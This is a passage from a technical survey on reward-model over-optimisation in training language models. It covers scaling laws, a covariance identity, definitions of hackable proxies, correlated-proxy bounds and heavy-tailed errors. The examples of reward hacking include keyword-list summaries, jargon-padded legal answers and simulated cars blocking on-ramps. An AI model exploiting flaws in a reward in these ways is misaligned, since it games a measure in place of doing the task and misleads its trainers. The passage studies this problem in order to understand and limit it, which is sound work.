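Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a given proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and the formula predicted the new results well.

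Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the score peaks at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

In an invented case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-n peak is at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which reaches 4 when n is about 147.

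| n | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples per prompt bring 90% of the possible gain in the gold score. After its peak, the score declines slowly and returns to its starting level only at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n sampling with a few dozen candidates would therefore show transfer and almost no over-optimisation.

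With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d=e^3\approx20$, a KL divergence of about 400. This peak is far more sensitive to $\beta$. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20, the best-of-n peak moves from a KL divergence of 4 to 6.25, while the reinforcement-learning peak moves from about 400 to about 3,000. These coefficients are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. KL divergence therefore can't be used to judge which of two methods has optimised harder. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

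A good fit to the reinforcement-learning formula is no evidence that an improving stage must come first, because with positive coefficients the formula gives an early improvement whatever the reward is like. When $d$ is below 1, $\log d$ is negative, so the term with $\beta$ adds to the gain. The slope at the origin is also infinite, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails there. It describes the later part of training.

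### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$ and therefore higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so nearly all of the benefit came from a slower decline after the early gains. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall mainly to the proxy's errors on text unlike its training data.

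More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both much smaller than the models that laboratories train now.

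In these experiments, the gold score depended only on the model's KL distance from its starting point, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. At any given distance, it raised only the proxy score. This conflicts with Lambert's claim that a higher penalty gives less over-optimisation at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, so the disagreement remains open.

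The formula also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh data during the run should increase the total gain. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$. The total exceeds the gain from covering $d$ in one round by $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) support the direction of this prediction, since over-optimisation shrank from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared entirely.

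### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

If the rise and fall came only from reward models and PPO, simpler methods should avoid it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither PPO nor a separate reward model, since the language model in effect serves as its own reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and changes the language model's parameters so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model.

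In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, models did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

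The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as that formula. The results confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show which of the two formulas is better.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of model size, but they held the reward model fixed while enlarging the language model. In DPO a single network serves as both the language model and the reward model, so a larger model also has a better implicit reward, and better rewards raised the peak in the earlier experiments. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a correction for length, which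 changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation.

A model can go wrong even when there is no reward model to exploit. Suppose the data contain one prompt and two answers, and the raters split evenly between them. The training objective depends only on the balance between the two answers. A model that gives each a probability of 50% fits the data perfectly, but so does a model that gives each the same tiny probability and puts almost all the probability on a third answer that no rater saw.

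### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found smooth trends in the effect of reward-model size, but the effect of data was less regular. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives a rule for the effect of data. The achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the KL budget.

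The rule comes from a simplified model. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of them suits any given prompt. The starting model picks among the suitable answers without any information about their scores, so on average it gets the mean. Someone then compares $M$ pairs of answers. The trained model can use the results, but it can't move further than $K$ from the starting model. Its average gain $\Delta$ then obeys

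$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. By a standard inequality, a shift of $K$ can raise the average of a bell-curve score by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the model picks the highest-scoring of the $2pM$ answers, and the highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

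One method comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when the data and the budget are large. It compares every pair within a set of $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives their complete ranking, and then picks the best suitable answer from that set.

If the rule is right, extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. Doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The budget $K$ should also grow slowly. Setting it well below $\log(pM)$ wastes some of the information in the data, while setting it well above risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain. The right value depends on $p$, which is hard to know in practice.

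To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold scorer labelled up to 300,000 pairs of them. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels as proxies. For each amount of training data, they ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

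For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish its fit from that of $\sqrt{\log M}$. With the larger proxies and accurate labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. When the researchers drew the labels at random according to the difference in gold scores, which changed about a third of them, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The slow growth is therefore well established in this setting, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

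The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand, so part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

The theory explains why the gold score levels off better than it explains why the score falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimising the proxy harder may stop raising the gold score but can never lower it on average. A fall requires a proxy that misestimates the expected gold score from its data, as real reward models do. Aouad and colleagues study selection among a model's samples, and leave training the model and human preferences to future work.

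### What a synthetic gold scorer leaves out

Both sets of scaling laws measure proxies against the gold scorer, so they can't measure how far the gold scorer itself departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. If the gold scorer and the proxies shared a flaw, it would inflate both scores, and the plotted peak would come later than the peak in real quality.

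One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem on a small scale. By the proxy's score, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which got 0.48 from the gold scorer. The best of 100 described a tornado and got −0.34, and the best of 30,000, a sentence about potholes letting in water, got 0.55. The pothole sentence had the highest gold score of the three, although the correct answer, "A sponge", had already appeared among the first 10.

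A synthetic scorer is also more consistent than people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of preferences for training and evaluation: human raters, a varied group of simulated raters with random errors added, and a single GPT-4 prompt. With both the human raters and the noisy simulation, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. With the GPT-4 prompt they didn't fall, even though it agreed with the majority of human raters more often than the simulated group did (68% against 65%). Anyone relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which makes win rates peak earlier. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't essential, but a simulation without it may place the peak too late.

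The simulation that gave the right shape could still be misleading about a particular model. When simulated raters compared the answers, PPO training on the simulated preferences raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people compared them, the trained model won 43% of the time and the starting model 44%. A model trained with PPO on human preferences won 55% of the time.

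### Curves with other shapes

Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't necessarily make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward that equals true quality plus a constant. This reward gives every text the wrong score but ranks all of them correctly, so selecting by it never does systematic harm.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as best-of-n sampling and similar methods optimise the proxy harder. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem that the true reward never changes direction more than once, provided it is bounded and not negative, is too strong as stated. For a counterexample, let $u$ be the share of texts that score lower on the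 proxy, and let the true reward be $1+\sin(\log(-\log u))$. This always lies between 0 and 2, but its average under best-of-n sampling keeps rising and falling forever as n grows. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for many rewards but not guaranteed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), however, a model trained with GRPO on legal questions seems to have skipped the improving stage. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of a 476-step run, the training reward was −0.350, −0.342 and −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33%. If training improved accuracy at all, the improvement ended within the first tenth of the run. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong since before training,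 and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

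## When a second metric rises or falls with the reward

Each of the four explanations fits some of the results, but none predicts whether a given metric will improve. A short calculation gives the condition that determines whether any held-out metric, or the target quality itself, rises or falls.

### The covariance identity

In the earlier formula for the distribution that training with a KL penalty aims at, write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the starting model and a larger λ means harder optimisation:

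$$p_\lambda(w)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)\,e^{\lambda r(w)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Let $g$ be a held-out metric and $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]$ its mean over the texts that the model writes at λ. The first step is to differentiate the logarithm of a text's probability:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log p_\lambda(w)=r(w)-\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z(\lambda)=r(w)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$$

The second equality holds because $Z$ is the sum of $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$ over all texts, and the derivative of its logarithm is the current mean reward. A text therefore gains probability when its reward is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by $g(w)\,p_\lambda(w)$ and adding up over all texts gives

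$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[g\,(r-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g,r)$$

The covariance is positive if, among the texts the model currently writes, those with above-average reward also tend to have above-average $g$. The held-out metric rises while the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. If $g$ is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the training reward can keep rising even when other metrics fall.

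The identity is standard in statistics, and several recent papers apply it to proxy rewards. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, uses it to state when a proxy rises while the true value stalls or falls. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves a version for reinforcement learning of language models. One small KL-regularised step changes each metric by the step size times its covariance with the reward, plus an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. Lu and Jiang extend the result to the clipped updates of PPO and GRPO, provided clipping removes little of the gradient.

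Their version takes the covariance among answers to the same prompt and then averages it over prompts, so agreement across prompts doesn't count. Two metrics may both give high scores to summaries of short articles and low scores to summaries of long ones, and so correlate strongly over a test set, but rank two summaries of the same article in opposite orders. Training can't replace a long article with a short one, so only the difference in ranking affects the outcome.

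The identity also shows how the competing explanations fit together. Take the earlier formula in which two metrics share a quality $q$ and a flaw $s$, and suppose that $q$, $s$ and the remaining errors are uncorrelated in the model's current output. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(m_1,m_2)=a_1a_2\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(q)+b_1b_2\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(s)$$

The first term is transfer through a common quality, and the second is the scoring artefact. Both depend on how much the model's texts still vary. Once the model writes consistently good text, $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(q)$ is small, and most of the remaining transfer comes through the artefact. The starting model matters because it supplies the variation, and reweighting can't improve a quality in which all of its texts are alike.

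### A worked example

Suppose a model writes four kinds of summary of an article. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of summary | Starting share | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| List of keywords | 0.01 | 4 | 0 |

The reward matches quality exactly for the first three kinds and is badly wrong for the fourth, keyword lists. Because keyword lists are rare, the correlation between reward and quality is still 0.85 at the start. Anyone who checked the reward on 100 samples would have a 37% chance of seeing no keyword lists, and in that case reward and quality would agree perfectly.

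Reweighting by $e^{\lambda r}$ multiplies the four shares by 1, $e^{\lambda}$, $e^{2\lambda}$ and $e^{4\lambda}$, before dividing by their sum.

| λ | Irrelevant | Partial | Complete | Keywords | Mean reward | Mean quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% | 10% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 18% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 18% | 37% | 26% | 19% | 1.66 | 0.89 | −0.07 |
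| 2 | 1% | 7% | 14% | 77% | 3.44 | 0.36 | −0.77 |

At first, the main change is that partial and complete summaries replace irrelevant ones, so quality rises with the reward. The covariance starts at 0.42, and keyword lists subtract only 0.02 from it. By λ = 1 they subtract 0.40, more than the 0.33 that the other three kinds of summary contribute in total. Quality peaks at about λ = 0.95, where the covariance crosses zero, and falls back to its starting level by about λ = 1.65.

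The correlation changed because the mix of texts changed, while the reward function stayed the same. Each unit of λ multiplies the ratio of keyword lists to complete summaries by about 7.4, taking it from 0.1 to 0.74 to 5.5. A kind of text can therefore stay too rare to notice for much of a run and then quickly become the most common kind.

### Early transfer is symmetric

The covariance of $g$ and $r$ is symmetric, so if two runs start from the same model, one trained on $r$ and the other on $g$, each run initially raises the other's metric at the same rate.

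The rates are easier to compare when both runs have moved the same small KL distance. For small λ, the KL divergence is about $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$. The gain in $g$ is then roughly

$$\rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of $g$, both measured on the starting model's texts. Training on $g$ directly gives the same expression with ρ = 1. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means that early training on either metric brings 70% of the gain on the other that direct training would have brought.

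In the captioning experiments, training on CIDEr raised METEOR, but training on METEOR lowered CIDEr. Because one correlation can't be both positive and negative, the identity implies that this one-sided pattern arose later in training or from something the identity leaves out, though Rennie and colleagues did not report this inference. The omitted factors include noisy updates and the table's scoring of each system's single preferred caption instead of a random sample of its captions.

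In the invented example, training on quality raises the mean reward from 0.63 to 1.12 at λ = 1 and 1.56 at λ = 2, with no later fall. Training on the reward raises quality at first but then lowers it to 0.36. In both runs, the metric not being trained on starts with the same slope, 0.42. The runs later diverge because keyword lists get the highest reward and the lowest quality, so only training on the reward makes them more common.

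By analogy, some captions that were rare at the start may have scored high on METEOR and low on CIDEr, with none scoring the opposite way. If so, and if the two metrics were positively correlated on the starting model's captions, CIDEr should have risen briefly at the beginning of the METEOR run. Computing CIDEr for a few early checkpoints would show whether it did.

### Tests in real training

Lu and Jiang trained small models on simple rule-based rewards, which makes transfer between rewards easy to measure. On mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, clarity (a marked final answer and visible steps) and conciseness (an answer shorter than the running average in training). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone and recorded its accuracy on held-out problems, which started at about 0.02.

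| Trained on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 |
| Clarity | 0.134 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.359 |

The clarity reward does not measure correctness, but accuracy rose under it, probably because the accuracy check only counts a marked final answer. Under the conciseness reward, accuracy peaked at step 10 and then dropped to zero. This matches the worked example, where cutting some words does no harm at first, but eventually the shortest answers contain no solution.

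When Lu and Jiang trained on all three rewards together, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 before falling to 0.36. They ran 30 such experiments on this benchmark, using three models and ten ways of combining the rewards. In 19 of them, accuracy dropped substantially from its peak while another measure improved, and 18 of those 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, almost every method improved all three measures. So the same rewards can improve together on one model and conflict on another. This is consistent with the identity, because the covariance depends on which texts a model writes.

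They also measured the covariances directly, with mixed results. In an instruction-following task, the reward combined the share of instructions obeyed, conciseness and a "helpfulness" score that counted words up to 150. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined reward on 42% of prompts, far more than either of the other objectives. It ended 0.04 lower (with a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs), while the share of instructions obeyed rose by 0.19. The covariances thus identified the weakest objective. But averaged over prompts, helpfulness had a tiny positive covariance, which strictly predicts a tiny rise rather than a fall.

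The mismatch was worse in a summarisation experiment. Coverage, measured as ROUGE-L recall, fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, yet its covariance with the reward was negative on only about 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to their law describing only a single small step. That can't be the full explanation, because many small steps with a positive covariance should still add up to a rise. The network's updates probably weren't pure reweighting. The same parameters determine the probability of every text, so making one sampled summary more likely also changes the probability of others that the model never sampled.

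According to another first-order identity, the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages (how far the reward exceeds the baseline) determines how a model's entropy changes from step to step. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between this covariance and the entropy change in actual runs, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one people use. Such covariances are best treated as an explanation of why metrics move together or apart, and as a rough warning sign during training.

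### Proxies that can never mislead

If the covariance can change sign, we might look for a proxy that can be raised without ever lowering the other reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines such a proxy strictly. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies (here, two versions of the model) where one has the higher mean on the first reward and the other has the higher mean on the second. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and no change that raises one mean can lower the other.

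Almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change to the model raises the mean of one while lowering the mean of the other. If the model may use any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a mean score is a sum weighted by the model's probabilities, and two non-constant sums of this kind that never move in opposite directions must be rescaled versions of each other.

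Even a proxy that ranks every text correctly can fail the test. This happens in the example if we remove the keyword lists and raise the quality of a complete summary from 2 to 3. A model that always writes partial summaries then has a mean reward of 1 and a mean quality of 1. A model that writes complete summaries 45% of the time and irrelevant ones 55% of the time has a mean reward of 0.9 and a mean quality of 1.35. Moving from the second model to the first therefore raises the mean reward but lowers the mean quality.

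However, reweighting by $e^{\lambda r}$ would never make that change. When two scores rank texts in the same order, their covariance is never negative, so average quality can't fall as λ increases. The strict definition covers every possible change from one model to another, including changes that reinforcement learning is unlikely to make.

Restricting the available policies makes more proxies safe. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, whose owner values the rooms equally but rewards it for only some of them. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because leaving out the kitchen loses some information but never reverses the owner's preference between two policies. Rewarding the attic alone is hackable because cleaning only the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice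 as much. For any finite set of policies, there is at least one unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither equivalent nor constant.

Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They call their definition conservative and say future work should examine when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

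### What a starting correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address that question with a weaker requirement. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which for a language model is the starting model. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

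One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Under this definition, a model can be over-optimised without reward hacking. In the summary example, quality starts to fall at about λ = 0.95 but stays above its starting level until about λ = 1.65. The model is reward hacking in this narrower sense only after that second point.

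Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what optimising a correlated proxy does to the true reward. Let $\delta_r$ be the gain in the proxy and $\delta_q$ the gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations measured on the starting model's texts. If the starting correlation is ρ, then

$$\delta_q\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\delta_r-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the starting model. It uses the ratio of a text's probability in the trained model to its probability in the starting model. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the trained model's texts, minus 1. The bound assumes that the starting model could write any text that the trained model writes.

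Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation:

$$\delta_q\;\ge\;\rho\,\delta_r-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\delta_r^2}$$

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) state in *Steered Not Stirred* that, for a change of any size, the gain in any metric exactly equals its covariance, under the starting model, with the ratio of new to old probabilities. We can split quality, in standard deviations, into ρ times the reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with the reward.

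The reward part gains $\rho\,\delta_r$. The correlation contains no information about the remainder, which could fall. But the probability ratio has variance $\chi^2$, of which the reward's gain accounts for $\delta_r^2$, so the remainder can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2-\delta_r^2}$.

Both bounds are close to exact in the worked example:

| λ | Reward gain | χ² | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Actual change in quality |
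|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 3.8 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 58.7 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

At λ = 1, the bound alone would have been enough to prove that quality had improved. The bound fits this closely because the example is nearly a worst case. All of the reward's error is in one rare kind of text, and training puts the extra probability on that text. With ordinary errors spread over many texts, quality would usually exceed the bound.

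However, the guarantee covers only small changes to the model, even when the two metrics are highly correlated on the starting model's texts. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$. At a KL divergence of 10, about that of best-of-60,000 sampling, it is at least 22,000. The reward would then have to rise by at least 78 standard deviations for the first bound to rule out a loss if the starting correlation were 0.85, and by at least 21 if it were 0.99.

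The bound suggests penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. A rare text that training has made 1,000 times as likely counts for about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

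| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Although the proxy correlated with the true reward on the starting model's answers, optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward by 7.2 points. With either a KL or a chi-squared penalty, the true reward rose slightly. The difference between the two penalties' results, 0.13, is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence for having a penalty than for preferring chi-squared. Liu and colleagues point out that the original study tuned its method using the true reward, which designers normally can't do. The "true" reward is itself a model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

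One common training method already limits the chi-squared divergence. It samples texts, keeps those that meet some criterion and trains the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this method solves an improvement problem with a chi-squared limit, and that the data determine the limit. Exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate, though it may barely raise it. If a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of exact imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

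If a text's chance of being kept is proportional to its reward $r$, the whole first round changes the mean of another metric $g$ by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,r)/\mathbb{E}_0[r]$, the starting covariance divided by the starting mean reward. In the summary example, mean quality rises from 0.59 to 1.25 and mean reward rises to 1.51. Exponential reweighting to the same mean reward gives a quality of only 0.89, because it multiplies the share of keyword lists by about 15 instead of 6. Each later round starts from a new mix of texts, so the covariance changes too. Quality is still 1.25 after the second round, then drops to 1.09, 0.79 and 0.49 over the next three.

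Keeping only texts above a threshold is riskier. Russo warns that this can increase the gain but worsen alignment with the true objective. Keeping summaries with a reward of at least 2 would raise quality to 1.82, because ten in eleven of them are complete. Raising the threshold to 3 would leave only keyword lists, which have a quality of zero.

### Errors with heavy tails

A correlation averages over many texts, so a few with enormous errors may hardly affect it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how much such texts can matter when the proxy is the true quality plus an error.

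In the favourable case, the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. Since $e^{\lambda(q+e)}=e^{\lambda q}\,e^{\lambda e}$, reweighting acts on quality and error separately, and they stay independent. Mean quality then rises as much as it would from training on quality itself at the same λ. Raising the error uses up some of the KL budget but does not lower quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

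With heavy-tailed errors in the reward, a model can raise its mean reward a lot while hardly changing. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion texts. A model that produces such texts 1% of the time raises its mean reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.15. If the errors are above 100,000, they need to occur only once in 10,000 texts for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the mean error by at most 0.55.

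In the heavy-tailed case, the reward rises almost without limit, but the average quality of the model's texts barely changes because at least 99% of them stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They think training with an ordinary KL penalty may not find such a solution, but consider it likely when designers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

Selecting texts by their scores has the same problem. Suppose half of all texts are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The table gives the odds that a text with a given proxy score is good, both when the proxy's error is normal and when it is heavy-tailed (a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

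| Proxy score | Odds with normal error | Odds with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | Astronomical | 1.04 to 1 |

A higher score is always better evidence of a good text when the error is normal, but with the heavy-tailed error, a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-n selection and uses the shape of the error's tail to explain where expected true reward starts to fall as the score rises.

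Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with the larger model, 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed in most of these tests, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find worse cases, but catastrophic Goodhart doesn't seem to explain ordinary over-optimisation.

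Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality could not produce the falls in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality, because the features that produce a large error also tend to make a text worse. In the keyword-list example, the only summaries with an error are among the worst. Selection can still fail to improve quality when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which only texts of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then go to middling texts whose errors happen to raise their scores, and as selection gets stricter, average quality returns to where it started.

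Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and many rewards for text are capped by design, such as BLEU at 100 and rubric scores at the total points available. But the covariance can still change sign when the reward is capped. In the summary example, no reward is above 4, and quality still falls below its starting level.

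## Whether approval by held-out judges means better text

The covariance condition applies to the target quality as it does to any other measure, but designers can't compute the target quality. For open-ended text, they usually rely on language-model judges that weren't used in training. A judge can share a flaw with the reward, such as length bias, and even human raters approve wrong answers when rushed.

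In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the same trained model in two ways and got opposite results. Strong judges first graded its answers with the rubrics used in training, then compared them with the starting model's answers without a rubric.

### A rubric reward and a panel of three judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, the verifier returns $g_k=1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

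$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

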